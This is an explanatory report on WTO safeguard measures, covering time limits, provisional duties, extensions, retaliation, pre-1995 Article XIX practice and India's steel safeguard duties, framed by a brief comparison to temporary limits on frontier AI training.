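# WTO safeguard measures: time-limited trade restrictions and what they suggest for limits on frontier AI training

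## What a safeguard measure is and how long it may last

A safeguard measure is a temporary tariff or quota that a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may place on a product when a surge of imports causes or threatens serious injury to the domestic industry that makes it. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, a treaty in force since 1 January 1995, sets the rules for all members. A safeguard may last up to four years at first and eight years in total. The government must loosen it while it is in force and, after it ends, must wait before placing a new safeguard on the same product.

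The drafters wanted governments to be able to act fast in an emergency but did not want the protection to become permanent. Anyone designing a temporary halt to training the most capable AI models has to solve the same problem.

Governments have lately turned to safeguards more often. IELP Blog's *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026), a post on a trade-law site, reports 21 new investigations by June 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and 4 in 2022. The record for a full year is 34, in 2002. The countries investigating include Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which seldom use safeguards, and the products include structural steel, soda ash, rice, doors and breakfast cereals.

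### Concessions and the emergency exit

WTO members exchange promises to limit tariffs. One government might agree never to charge more than 10 per cent on imported bicycles, and another might agree in return to cap its tariff on wheat. Trade lawyers call such a promise a concession and the capped rate a binding. The first government may charge 6 per cent on bicycles, but 25 per cent would break its promise. It must also, as a rule, charge every member the same rate, a principle misleadingly called most-favoured-nation treatment. Congressional Digest's *Anti-Dumping, Subsidies, and Safeguards* (2005) describes binding tariffs and applying them equally to all members as key to the smooth flow of trade in goods.

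A concession is valuable because it is hard to take back. An exporter will build a factory to serve a foreign market only if the tariff is likely to stay low after the factory opens. But a concession that is hard to take back is also risky to give, because no government can foresee which of its industries will be in trouble ten years later.

Montaguti (2003), in *Safeguard Measures*, a course module for the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, notes that bilateral trade agreements from before 1947 already included safeguards. Negotiators added them as a "safety valve" because a government whose home market was in turmoil might otherwise withdraw from the whole agreement, leaving trade less free than if it had restricted a single product for a while. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2009* (2009) discusses the risk that governments' promises lose value if safeguards are too easy to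 use, and that the rules may not last if safeguards are almost impossible to use.

Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO later absorbed, allows a government to suspend a concession "for such time as may be necessary" to deal with the injury, with no limit in years. The Agreement on Safeguards added time limits but did not replace Article XIX, so a safeguard today has to satisfy both texts.

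### How a safeguard differs from an anti-dumping duty

Safeguards are among the exceptions called trade remedies. *Trade Remedies* (Khilji, 2026), a set of WTO training slides, distinguishes remedies for "unfair" trading practices from safeguards, which respond to "excessive" import competition.

A safeguard restricts fair trade. The foreign producers may have done nothing except make a good product cheaply, whereas an anti-dumping duty, the most common remedy against unfair trade, is an extra tariff on particular exporters that the government has found to be selling at unfairly low prices. A government that imposes a safeguard admits that its own industry cannot keep up for now, and IELP Blog repeats a common description of safeguards as "honest protectionism". Montaguti quotes a ruling on Argentine footwear restrictions by the Appellate Body, the second level of WTO dispute settlement.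 It concluded that because a safeguard restricts fair trade, governments and judges must treat it as an extraordinary step and read its conditions in that light.

A safeguard also covers imports from every source. Article 2.2 forbids a government to restrict only the country whose exports do the most harm, though small developing-country suppliers get an exemption. Economists tend to like this rule. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, pointed out that a duty on one country's goods pushes buyers towards other foreign suppliers who may be less efficient, so the importing country pays more and its industry gets less relief. A restriction on all sources avoids that loss. Bown also made the political argument that an anti-dumping duty blames foreigners for a domestic industry's weakness, and that the quarrel can grow into a formal dispute.

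Governments nevertheless preferred to accuse exporters of dumping. Bown counted 20 safeguards between 1995 and 2000, and 333 definitive anti-dumping measures between 1995 and 1997 alone. He attributed the gap to incentives. A government that takes a safeguard may owe its trading partners something in return, while one that imposes even a doubtful anti-dumping duty can often settle the resulting dispute by dropping the duty and refunding what it collected.

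### What a government must show first

Under Article 3, a government may apply a safeguard only after its competent authorities have investigated, following procedures the country has already published. The authorities must give public notice and let importers, exporters and other interested parties present evidence, reply to one another and argue over whether a restriction would be in the public interest. They must then publish a report with their findings and reasons on every pertinent issue of fact and law. If a trading partner later challenges the measure, the judges look to the reasons in that report, so the government cannot make up for inadequate reasons with better arguments afterwards.

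The investigation must establish that imports have increased, either absolutely or relative to domestic production (Article 2.1). If imports hold steady at 100,000 tonnes a year while domestic output falls from 400,000 tonnes to 200,000, imports rise from a quarter of domestic production to half, which is a relative increase. A government may act on a relative increase, but its trading partners may then retaliate sooner than if the increase were absolute.

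Article XIX also requires that the surge result from "unforeseen developments" and from the effect of the country's own trade obligations. The newer treaty does not repeat this condition, but the Appellate Body held that it still applies. According to *Unforeseen Developments Before and After US Safeguard Measure on PV Products*, governments failed to meet it in almost all safeguard disputes.

Article 4 defines serious injury as "a significant overall impairment in the position of a domestic industry". The industry means all producers of the like or directly competitive product, or those who together make a major proportion of it, so injury to a few firms in a healthy sector does not qualify. Article 4.2 requires the authorities to evaluate all relevant factors that they can measure objectively, including the rate and amount of the import increase, the share of the market that imports have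 taken, and changes in sales, production, productivity, capacity utilization, profits and losses, and employment.

A government may act on a threat of serious injury before the harm happens, provided the injury is "clearly imminent" and the finding rests on facts rather than "allegation, conjecture or remote possibility". Montaguti sees a tension in using facts about the past and present to support a finding about the future. The Appellate Body addressed this in a dispute over American restrictions on lamb. It held that serious injury must be highly likely and on the very verge of occurring, and that the most recent data deserve the most weight.

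The last element is the causal link. Imports need not be the only cause of the injury, but the authorities may not blame them for harm that something else did. Montaguti sets her students a case that shows the difficulty. A country's porcelain makers sell 55 per cent of their output abroad. Their main export market falls into an economic crisis, two of the largest firms go bankrupt, and imports into the home market rise only slightly. The survivors ask for protection. Investigators in that country would have to separate the damage from lost exports from the damage done by imports, and explain in express terms how they did so. Comparing the two and declaring imports the larger cause would not do. (How panels have applied these tests is clearest from measures that governments withdrew after losing.)

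A government that meets these conditions may restrict imports only as far as needed to prevent or remedy the injury and help the industry adjust. It may use a higher tariff, a quota, or a tariff-rate quota, which admits a certain volume at a low or zero duty and charges more beyond it. Under Article 5.1, a quota should normally allow at least the average volume of imports in the last three representative years. Article 5.2 allows one exception to equal treatment. If imports from certain countries have grown out of proportion to the rest, a government may give those countries a smaller share of a quota after consultations in the WTO's Committee on Safeguards. This exception requires actual injury, not just a threat of it, and cannot be extended beyond the first four years.

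### The first 200 days

In "critical circumstances", where delay would cause damage that would be difficult to repair, Article 6 allows a government to impose a provisional measure before its full investigation ends. The government must first reach a preliminary finding, based on clear evidence, that the rise in imports has seriously injured the industry or threatens to do so. In *Article 6, Provisional Measures*, a chapter of a commentary on the treaty, Piérola-Castro (2022) refers to irreparable damage, which is slightly stronger than the treaty's wording.

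A provisional measure may last at most 200 days, and the government cannot renew it. If the full investigation does not find that imports caused or threatened serious injury, the government must promptly refund the duties it collected. A provisional measure should take the form of a tariff because customs can refund a duty but cannot restore the sales an exporter lost under a quota. Montaguti reads the article as permitting only tariffs, but the treaty uses the word "should", which leaves some doubt, and no panel had ruled on the point when she wrote.

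The 200 days also count towards the four-year and eight-year limits, so a government that starts early does not get a longer total period of protection.

### Four years, and what it takes to extend

A definitive measure is one that follows the full investigation. Under Article 7.1, it may last only as long as necessary to prevent or remedy serious injury and to facilitate adjustment, and no longer than four years. If an industry could recover in two years, the measure may not last the full four.

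The time rules depend on the concept of adjustment, which covers the changes a protected industry makes to become able to compete or to move its resources elsewhere. Montaguti describes a safeguard as "breathing time" for that purpose. The treaty does not define adjustment or list what would count as evidence of it.

To extend a safeguard past four years, the government must investigate again and find, under Article 7.2, that the industry would still suffer serious injury without the safeguard and that there is evidence the industry is adjusting. In Montaguti's view, the first finding requires economic data from the period since the measure began, and the second requires proof that adjustment has started. The government must send its evidence of adjustment to the Committee on Safeguards.

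Together, the two findings should limit extensions to industries that have begun to adjust but still need protection. That excludes an industry that has done nothing with its four years, as well as one that has fully recovered. But most industries that want more protection can describe themselves as partly adjusted. The importing government makes both findings about its own industry, so the strictness of the test depends a good deal on whether anyone outside challenges the result.

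Article 7.3 caps a safeguard measure at eight years in total, including the provisional measure, the first period and every extension. The cap applies automatically, even if the industry is still injured, and only developing countries may exceed it.

### Loosening and the mid-term review

Under Article 7.4, a government that expects its safeguard to last more than one year must liberalize it progressively, at regular intervals, while it is in force, in practice by cutting the extra duty or enlarging the quota. The government announces the timetable when it notifies the measure, so the industry knows from the start roughly how much protection it will have each year. The treaty does not fix the size of the steps. A 30 per cent duty that falls at regular intervals over four years meets the requirement whether it ends at 15 per cent or 27 per cent.

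If a measure is to last more than three years, the government that imposed it must also review the situation itself by the halfway point and, "if appropriate", withdraw the measure or loosen it faster. The government can conclude that nothing needs to change, but it must report the results of the review to the WTO.

An extended measure may not be more restrictive than it was at the end of the first period, so a government cannot cut a duty from 20 per cent to 10 and then return to 20 in the fifth year. Under the treaty, the loosening "should" continue during the extension, a weaker word than the "shall" used for the first period.

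### The waiting period

After a safeguard ends, Article 7.5 bars the government from applying another to the same product for as long as the old one lasted or for two years, whichever is longer. Montaguti calls this a "cooling off" period and says it stops governments from using a series of temporary measures to close a market permanently.

Article 7.6 shortens the waiting period for very short safeguards. If a measure lasted 180 days or less, the government may apply another such measure once a year has passed since the first was introduced, provided it has not done so more than twice in the preceding five years. For example, a government that restricts imports of a seasonal fruit from 1 January to 29 June 2027, which is exactly 180 days, may do so again from 1 January 2028 instead of waiting until the middle of 2029, as the ordinary two-year minimum would require.

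The waiting period is limited in two ways. First, it applies to a product, so an industry that makes several products could still ask for a safeguard on another of them. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a plain-language summary from the United States Commerce Department, instead describes it as protecting against further action for the same industry. Second, it restricts only safeguards. Under Article 11.1(c), the treaty does not govern restrictions that a government takes under other provisions of the GATT, so an anti-dumping duty or a renegotiated tariff binding can take effect the day after a safeguard expires.

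### Compensation and retaliation

A government that imposes a safeguard upsets the balance of concessions with its trading partners, who made concessions of their own in return for the one they lose. Under Article 8, it must try to restore that balance. It must consult the main exporting countries beforehand, and the two sides may agree on compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods that those countries sell. Bown observed that before 1995 the two sides often struggled to find a tariff cut that suited both.

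If 30 days of consultation produce no agreement, an affected exporting country may retaliate by withdrawing concessions "substantially equivalent" to those it has lost, which the treaty calls suspension of concessions. For example, it may raise its own tariffs on goods from the country with the safeguard. It must act within 90 days of the start of the measure and give the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods 30 days' written notice. The Council can disapprove the suspension.

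Under Article 8.3, partners may not retaliate during the first three years of a safeguard if the government acted on an absolute increase in imports and the measure conforms to the Agreement. Bown regarded the delay as a deliberate inducement. Under the old rules a government had to compensate its partners or face retaliation as soon as it acted, but under the new ones it could often go three years without either. After that the old rule of reciprocity returns. The Commerce Department's guide simplifies this to a duty to pay compensation for any time beyond three years, but the government is required to seek a balance of concessions, and its partners may retaliate if it fails.

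The second condition has caused trouble because the treaty does not specify who decides whether a measure conforms. If an exporting country can decide for itself, it can declare almost any safeguard unlawful and retaliate at once, so the three-year delay has little effect. If only a WTO panel can decide, the exporter has to win a case first, and by then the safeguard may be near its end. Montaguti reported an argument for leaving the decision to dispute settlement, and one instance in which a member that could have retaliated waited for the rulings. The first condition is easier to apply. On the reading she describes, exporters can retaliate immediately against a safeguard that rests only on a relative increase, as with the steady 100,000 tonnes above.

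### Developing countries

Article 9 treats developing countries more leniently, both when they face a safeguard and when they impose one. A developing country's exports are exempt if they make up no more than 3 per cent of imports of the product, as long as all the developing countries within that limit together supply no more than 9 per cent. If three developing countries supply 0.5, 0.75 and 3.5 per cent, only the first two are exempt.

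A developing country that imposes a safeguard may keep it for up to ten years, two more than other countries may. It must then wait half as long as the measure lasted, and at least two years, before it can restrict the same product again. After a ten-year safeguard it waits five years, while a developed country that keeps one for eight years waits eight.

### Who decides and who checks

The importing government makes every decision described so far. Its own authorities decide whether the industry has been injured, choose the size and length of the measure, review it and judge whether the industry is adjusting. No international body has to approve a safeguard before it starts.

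The check comes from publicity and the possibility of a legal challenge. Under Article 12, a government must immediately notify the Committee on Safeguards, which any member may join, when it opens an investigation, finds injury, or decides to apply or extend a measure. It must notify a provisional measure before taking it. Governments vary in how quickly they notify. The European Union opened an investigation into composite input materials on 23 November 2026 and notified it the same day (WTO, *EU launches safeguard investigation into certain composite input materials*, 2026). The Philippines opened one on pork on 9 October 2026 and notified it on 21 October (WTO, *The Philippines launches safeguard investigation on pork*, 2026).

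Under Article 13, the Committee monitors how members apply the treaty and reports on it each year. If an affected country asks, the Committee can determine whether a government followed the required procedures. If the government imposing the safeguard asks, it can review whether threatened retaliation is equivalent. Its listed functions do not include shortening or ending a measure.

The Committee mostly gives trading partners a forum for complaints. At its meeting of 26 October 2026, it reviewed safeguard actions on 39 products, and its agenda had a record 48 items on such actions (WTO, 2026). The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye commented on an EU investigation into hybrid cars that had not yet begun. The EU replied that it would notify any such investigation it opened. Brazil asked members to be clearer about which developing countries they were exempting.

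A country that wants a ruling on substance has to bring a dispute under Article 14. A panel of trade experts then examines whether the government's published reasons support its findings. The losing side may appeal, but the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the members have not filled its seats. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, under an arrangement called the MPIA. IELP Blog noted that these include Australia, Canada, the EU, New Zealand and the Philippines, which all opened safeguard investigations in 2026. The blog expected that a dispute among them could let arbitrators re-examine the Appellate Body's controversial rulings on safeguards.

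### A worked timeline

Suppose a developed country puts a provisional duty on imported steel pipe on 1 January 2027. The provisional duty must end by 19 July, the 200th day. The authorities finish their investigation in time and find serious injury, and a definitive duty replaces the provisional one on 20 July. The provisional months count toward the first period, so that period may run only to 31 December 2030.

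The government sets the extra duty at 24 per cent for 2027 and cuts it by three percentage points each January, to 15 per cent in 2030. It completes its mid-term review by the end of 2028. If imports had risen in absolute terms and the measure conforms to the treaty, trading partners cannot retaliate before 2030. This waiting period starts on the first day of the provisional duty.

During 2030 the authorities investigate again. They find that the industry still needs protection and that it is adjusting, so the government extends the duty, starting at no more than 15 per cent. The extension may run to 31 December 2034, when the eight-year cap ends it. The waiting period then lasts another eight years, and no new safeguard may cover steel pipe until the end of 2042. (Article 6 counts provisional time towards the limits in Articles 7.1 to 7.3 without mentioning the waiting period in 7.5. On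 a narrow reading the wait would be up to 200 days shorter.)

The table sets this beside a measure that stops after three years and one that a developing country keeps as long as it can.

| Stage | Eight-year measure | Three-year measure | Ten-year measure (developing country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional duty begins | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Provisional duty must end by | 19 July 2027 | 19 July 2027 | 19 July 2027 |
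| Mid-term review due by | 31 December 2028 | Not required | 31 December 2028 |
| First period ends | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2030 |
| Extension ends | 31 December 2034 | No extension | 31 December 2036 |
| New safeguard possible from | 1 January 2043 | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2042 |

The three-year measure spares a government the mid-term review and a second investigation. It ends on the day the ban on retaliation would have run out, so a government that acted on an absolute increase in imports and followed the rules may never face retaliation. The government can also impose a new safeguard in 2033, ten years earlier than the government that used the full eight years. The commentary chapter *Article 7, Duration and Review of Safeguard Measures* (2022) treats the duration rules as a system of incentives for relatively short safeguards.

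The waiting period alone encourages short safeguards less than it seems to. Three years of protection followed by three without means protection half the time, and so does eight followed by eight. A shorter measure does let the government respond sooner if imports surge again. But the wait is at least two years, even after a one-year safeguard, so a government that expects to need protection for one year has some reason to ask for two.

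## Emergency import restrictions before 1995, when no time limit applied

Until 1995 a government could restrict imports under GATT Article XIX for as long as it thought necessary. It faced no four-year or eight-year limit, no mid-term review and no waiting period. The GATT decades therefore allow a rough comparison with the later WTO rules, because governments could use the same kind of emergency measure without a deadline.

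Article XIX let a government suspend, withdraw or modify a concession "for such time as may be necessary to prevent or remedy such injury", and had no other provision on duration. The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a chapter of an index to GATT practice, quotes a statement from the 1946 preparatory conference in London that the clause provided for "a temporary relaxation of commitments, not for a permanent revision". A speaker at the same conference expected emergency action to usually be short, but noted that the wording did not require it.

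### The hat dispute of 1951

The first dispute under Article XIX concerned women's hats. At Geneva in 1947 the United States had made tariff concessions on fur felt hats and hat bodies. Fashions changed, and imports in 1948–1950 rose well above those of 1946 and 1947. Steelman (1950), in *The Assistant to the President (Steelman) to the Secretary of State*, a letter from the White House, reported that the Tariff Commission, which investigated such cases, had unanimously recommended withdrawing the concession. The withdrawal took effect on 1 December 1950 and, as a British minister told Parliament in Hansard (1950), covered hats worth more than $9 and not more than $24 a dozen. The United States set no end date. (Lawyers often call the dispute *Hatters' Fur*, but hatters' fur, the raw material, was the subject of a separate American action from 1952 to 1958.)

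Czechoslovakia complained that the United States had not met the conditions of Article XIX. Its representative doubted that the industry needed so large an increase in duty and asked whether the GATT allowed prohibitive duties that kept an uneconomic industry alive. The working party that examined the complaint had eight member governments, including Czechoslovakia and the United States, according to the WTO's case summary, *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with regard to Article XIX*.

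The working party deferred heavily to the importing government. Its members agreed that a change in hat styles was not in itself an unforeseen development, but accepted that American negotiators could not have foreseen how far it would affect competition. The American delegation had wanted an even looser test, under which, according to a US State Department account, the negotiators' own statement that they had not foreseen the change would be enough. The working party thought the data on serious injury were inconclusive. It called the question largely a matter of economic and social judgment, and noted that it could not hear witnesses from the hat-making towns as the American authorities had. It then gave the United States the benefit of any reasonable doubt and concluded that Czechoslovakia had failed to disprove serious injury.

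Before 1995, a country challenging an emergency import restriction had little chance of winning. It had to prove that the importing country's industry was not facing serious injury, largely from figures the importing country had collected. The WTO Agreement on Safeguards now requires the importing government to justify its finding of injury.

The members disagreed more sharply about whether a withdrawal had to be temporary. In *The Acting Chairman of the United States Delegation to the Torquay Conference*, a confidential telegram to Washington, Corse (1951) reported that the Belgian, British and French members held that the phrase "for such time as may be necessary" applied to everything a government did under Article XIX, including withdrawing a concession. In their view, a government that wanted a permanent change had to renegotiate under Article XXVIII or obtain unanimous agreement. The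 Americans replied that this reading made the words "withdraw or modify" redundant, since "suspend" already covered every temporary action. Corse privately admitted that the time phrase clearly applied to everything after it.

The members other than the two parties to the dispute concluded that emergency action "should be of limited duration". They wanted the United States to track consumption, production and imports over the coming months, and to restore the concession, in whole or in part, once the industry could compete without the higher duties. But they set no deadline and let the United States decide when that point had been reached. According to the GATT minutes, one delegate already doubted that the restriction was still necessary when the GATT members met to adopt the report in October 1951.

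The restriction lasted until June 1956, five and a half years. Even then, the United States renegotiated the concession under Article XXVIII rather than return to its 1947 promise. Corse had foreseen one of the difficulties. Restoring the hat concession would have meant reopening deals in which the United States had compensated Italy with other concessions and agreed to let France renegotiate some of its own. Compensation reduced the harm to exporters, but it also gave everyone a reason to leave the restriction in place.

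### How long the restrictions lasted

The WTO index lists 150 actions that governments notified under Article XIX between 1950 and the end of 1994. More than half ended within four years, although no time limit applied. Some lasted only weeks. Switzerland, for example, raised its tariff on fresh dessert grapes on 3 September 1982 and lowered it again on 10 October.

A minority of the actions lasted more than eight years. Twelve of these had a recorded end date, and the other six were still open at the start of 1995 after more than eight years. The longest with an end date was Australia's restriction on used four-wheel-drive vehicles, which lasted 22 years. Germany's licensing of hard coal imports began in 1958 and still had no end date 36 years later.

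| Restriction | Began | Ended | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: hard coal | September 1958 | Still open in January 1995 | Over 36 years |
| Australia: used four-wheel-drive vehicles | April 1967 | July 1989 | 22 years |
| Germany: petroleum and shale oils | December 1964 | January 1982 | 17 years |
| Australia: alloy steels | April 1966 | June 1982 | 16 years |
| Spain: cheese | June 1966 | May 1980 | 14 years |
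| United States: dried figs | August 1952 | 1966 | 14 years |
| Australia: certain clothing | March 1975 | April 1988 | 13 years |

These dates understate how long protection lasted, because restrictions often continued after the emergency action ended. Thirteen of the 150 actions ended, like the hat case, in a renegotiated concession, and others ended when the government introduced a new ordinary tariff. A government could also start a new action immediately. Canada's quota on footwear other than rubber or canvas expired on 30 November 1981. A quota on non-leather footwear began the next day, another on leather footwear followed in July 1982, and the last of these restrictions ended in November 1988. The current waiting period might have prevented this, although Canada could have argued that the new quotas covered a partly different product.

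Textiles had their own regime, which began as a stopgap. In October 1961 a group of governments adopted a twelve-month arrangement on cotton textiles while they looked for a long-term solution. They replaced it in 1962 with a five-year arrangement, which they extended to the end of 1973. The Multifibre Arrangement, which added wool and man-made fibres, followed in 1974 for four years and was extended until the end of 1994. WTO members then took ten more years to dismantle its quotas, so the special treatment of textiles lasted 43 years in all.

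### Why governments avoided Article XIX

Many governments preferred not to use Article XIX, even though it let them keep an emergency restriction indefinitely. They avoided it because the restriction had to cover every supplier and they had to offer compensation or risk retaliation.

*Safeguards*, a chapter in a report by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, explains that compensation was difficult because the importing government had to cut its tariffs on some other product. The products that still had tariffs worth cutting tended to be those whose producers most wanted to keep them, so helping one industry meant conflict with another. Governments agreed on compensation less often over time. The GATT secretariat counted 20 agreements or offers up to 1987, 18 of them from before 1970.

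Retaliation became more common instead, and the lack of time limits caused trouble there too. In 1982 the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, proposed to withdraw concessions from Australia over restrictions on cars and footwear dating from 1974 and 1975. Australia objected that the EEC wanted to retaliate indefinitely, partly over a footwear measure that had already ended. The EEC answered that Australia's offer did not make up for seven years of injury to its producers, but no rule set how many years of harm counted.

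### Grey-area measures: the example of Japanese cars

From the 1970s, importing governments increasingly asked exporting countries to limit their own sales. Trade officials called these limits grey-area measures. The main kinds were voluntary export restraints, which the exporting country imposed, and orderly marketing arrangements, which were similar but negotiated.

The best-known example concerned cars. In 1980 the American car industry asked for protection under the US safeguard law, but the US International Trade Commission found that imports were not the main cause of the industry's difficulties. In May 1981, while Congress was considering a compulsory quota, Japan's government announced that it would limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million in the first year. It changed the limit several times and kept one in place until 1994.

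Japan had two reasons to agree. A quota written by Congress might have been tighter and harder to remove, and the restraint let Japanese firms keep the revenue from higher prices. If scarcity raised the price of each Japanese car by $500, for example, Japanese manufacturers and their dealers would receive an extra $840 million on 1.68 million cars. If the United States had instead used a tariff to raise the price by the same amount, most of that money would have gone to the US Treasury. American car buyers therefore paid Japanese firms a kind of compensation for the restraint. Those firms also lost sales, so whether they gained overall depended on how much the price rose.

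The arrangement avoided the compensation rule because the United States had not formally suspended any concession. It avoided review because the GATT acted on complaints from governments, and the two governments most concerned had agreed. Car buyers could not bring a case. Other exporting countries could complain, but they often gained from weaker Japanese competition.

Such restraints were not legal. In 1984 the GATT's Director-General wrote that they were "clearly contrary to the present rules" and were outside the GATT only because governments had not formally brought them there. A panel did examine a related arrangement in 1988, Japan's monitoring of semiconductor export prices. Japan argued that its measures were not legally binding, but the panel replied that the ban on export restrictions covered any government measure, whatever its legal status.

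Exporters did not always accept voluntary restraints freely. In a 1978 debate about British quotas on Korean television sets, a speaker complained that stronger countries often forced such restraints on weaker ones. The EEC had imposed the quotas openly under Article XIX, on Korea alone, and many GATT members condemned them as discriminatory. In June 1979 a voluntary restraint by Korea took effect and the EEC withdrew the quotas. Korean exporters still faced a limit, but the EEC no longer had to defend an emergency action before the other members.

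### The bargain in the Uruguay Round

Negotiators first tried to repair the system in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, from 1973 to 1979. They failed mainly because the EEC wanted the right to restrict imports from selected countries, which developing countries opposed. Negotiators also disagreed about how to define serious injury and who should supervise safeguards.

Governments agreed on time limits more easily, at least in principle. In 1982 trade ministers listed the elements of a future agreement, including the "temporary nature" of safeguards and their gradual loosening. By 1984 the chairman of the GATT Council had reported broad agreement that safeguards were temporary by definition. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took over the ministers' list, and governments signed the Agreement on Safeguards in April 1994. According to METI, the agreement's basic structure is said to come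 from section 201 of the US Trade Act of 1974, then the most developed safeguard law in the world.

The negotiators had to deal with Article XIX and the grey area together. A deadline on Article XIX alone would have given governments even more reason to use voluntary restraints, which had no deadline. If the negotiators had only banned voluntary restraints, importing countries would have been left with Article XIX, which was harder to use.

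Importing countries therefore accepted the four-year and eight-year limits and gave up grey-area measures. Under Article 11.1(b) of the WTO Agreement on Safeguards, a member "shall not seek, take or maintain" voluntary export restraints or similar measures. The word "seek" matters because importing countries usually pressed for these restraints. Article 11.3 also forbids governments from encouraging private companies to make equivalent arrangements.

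In return, importing countries gained the three-year delay on retaliation. METI describes this as a partial easing of Article XIX, adopted because the old rule was so strict that governments had turned to grey-area measures. The exception for quota shares in Article 5.2 also gave importers a little of the selectivity they had wanted in the 1970s.

Exporting countries gave up early retaliation but gained a deadline for ending each safeguard and a legal ground for refusing requests to limit their own exports. A footnote to Article 11 also allows the exporting country to administer a safeguard quota if both sides agree. This lets it keep some of the extra revenue from the higher price and decide which firms receive it. The quota must still meet all the other conditions for a safeguard.

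### Phasing out the old measures

Article 10 of the treaty required governments to end each existing Article XIX measure within eight years of first applying it or within five years of the WTO's start on 1 January 1995, whichever came later. For all seven measures listed as still open, the later date was the start of 2000. Germany's coal restriction could therefore have lawfully continued into its forty-second year.

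Grey-area measures had a shorter deadline. Under Article 11.2, governments had 180 days to give the Committee on Safeguards a timetable, and four years to end the measures or turn them into proper safeguards. Each importing member could keep one measure for an extra year, until 31 December 1999, if the exporting country agreed and the Committee accepted the extension.

An annex to the treaty lists one such exception, for restraints on Japanese vehicles sold to the European Communities (EC), then the EU's name at the WTO. It covered passenger cars, off-road vehicles, light commercial vehicles and light trucks, including those shipped in parts for assembly. Because the annex specified the products, the two parties and the end date, extending the arrangement would have meant openly breaking or amending the treaty. METI reports that all remaining grey-area measures had ended by 31 December 1999.

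### What a comparison with later safeguards can show

Governments used safeguards more often after accepting time limits. The WTO counts 213 measures from 1995 to 2023, or about seven a year. An earlier edition of METI's *Safeguards* counts 96 from 1970 to 1994, or fewer than four a year. The increase cannot be credited to the time limits, because the same treaty banned the main alternative to safeguards and made trading partners wait before retaliating, and the WTO had more members than the GATT.

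The governments using safeguards also changed. Australia, Canada, the United States and the EU (including its predecessors) took 74 of the 96 measures between 1970 and 1994. From 1995 to 2018 they took 11 of 173, while India alone took 22 and Indonesia 18. A difference in average length between the two periods might therefore reflect differences in the countries and industries involved. The older figures leave out textile quotas, which came under the Multifibre Arrangement, and voluntary restraints, which governments did not have to notify as safeguards.

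The old list is more useful for estimating how often a cap would have mattered. At most 18 of the 150 actions would have reached an eight-year limit. Roughly a third lasted more than four years and would have needed a second investigation and evidence of adjustment. Most would have ended in time anyway, so the caps would mainly have affected long cases such as German coal and Australian off-road vehicles, where no one had to reconsider whether the emergency was over.

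Even in those cases, GATT governments could replace emergency duties with renegotiated tariffs or voluntary restraints when that suited them. The Agreement on Safeguards banned voluntary restraints but still allowed governments to renegotiate tariffs or use other routes, such as the national-security grounds on which the United States has restricted steel and aluminium imports since 2018.

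## India's steel duties: the 200-day provisional measure in use

India has twice put a provisional safeguard duty on flat steel while its officials were still investigating. It imposed the first, of 20 per cent, in September 2015 and made its final decision two days before the 200-day limit. The definitive duty that followed ended in March 2018. It imposed the second, of 12 per cent, in April 2025 but missed the limit, so importers paid no safeguard duty for 53 days between the provisional duty and the definitive one, which runs until April 2028.

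### The 2015 duty

Three large producers, Steel Authority of India, Essar Steel and JSW Steel, applied on 27 July 2015 for a protective duty on hot-rolled coil, a basic steel product used in cars, buildings and machinery. The Director General of Safeguards, the official then in charge of such cases, opened an investigation on 7 September and issued preliminary findings two days later. On 14 September India's Ministry of Finance imposed a 20 per cent duty for 200 days through *Notification No. 2/2015-Customs (SG)* (2015).

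Because the duty was imposed so quickly, the evidence came almost entirely from the applicants, whose figures officials had checked by visiting their plants. India's Director General of Safeguards recorded in *Safeguard investigation concerning imports of Hot-rolled flat products* (2016) that importers and exporters received questionnaires only on the day the investigation opened. They had 30 days to reply, but the duty began a week after the investigation opened.

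According to the preliminary findings, which TaxGuru reproduced in *Director General (DG) of Safeguards Recommends Imposition of Provisional Safeguard Duty* (2015), imports rose from 1.29 million tonnes in 2013–14 to 2.54 million in 2014–15. The Director General multiplied the figure for April to June 2015 by four to estimate 3.38 million for 2015–16. On that estimate, imports' share of the Indian market had risen from 6 to 12 per cent in two years, and the applicants' share had fallen from 45 to 37 per cent.

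The evidence of injury was more mixed, and the finding of serious injury depended heavily on a single bad quarter. The applicants' production, employment and capacity use had stayed level, and their stocks had risen by only 3 per cent. The damage was to prices and profits. Imported steel cost 22 per cent less in the latest quarter than a year earlier, and the applicants had started to lose money. Yet their profit per tonne had been 35 per cent higher in 2014–15 than in the year before, even though imports had almost doubled.

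To justify a provisional duty, the Director General also had to find critical circumstances. Most of the reasons given repeated the evidence of injury: imports had surged, prices had fallen and profits had turned into losses. The most direct evidence on whether delay would cause harm came from the industry. It said that in July Chinese and other producers had offered steel at $320–350 a tonne for delivery in September and October, and that Indian customers were using these offers to demand prices below the cost of production.

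The Director General completed the investigation on 15 March 2016. Two weeks later India's Ministry of Finance, in *Notification No. 01/2016-Customs (SG)* (2016), imposed the definitive duty, 197 days after the provisional one had begun. The ministry counted the measure's two and a half years from 14 September 2015. The rate stayed at 20 per cent for the first year, then fell to 18, 15 and 10 per cent for six months each.

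The ministry narrowed the measure further by exempting developing countries other than China and Ukraine, although the preliminary findings had included all developing countries. It also exempted steel priced at or above a minimum import price that India had introduced in February 2016, while the investigation was still open. In August, *Notification No. 2/2016-Customs (SG)* (2016) added specific exemption prices to the measure.

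### The 2025 duty and the 53-day gap

India's officials took longer over the preliminary stage in the next case. They opened the investigation on 19 December 2024, according to the case calendar in *India*, a page on the Vietnamese trade-remedies site antidumping.vn. The Directorate General of Trade Remedies, which now handles safeguards, issued preliminary findings 89 days later, on 18 March 2025. This gave exporters time to respond before the government restricted their sales.

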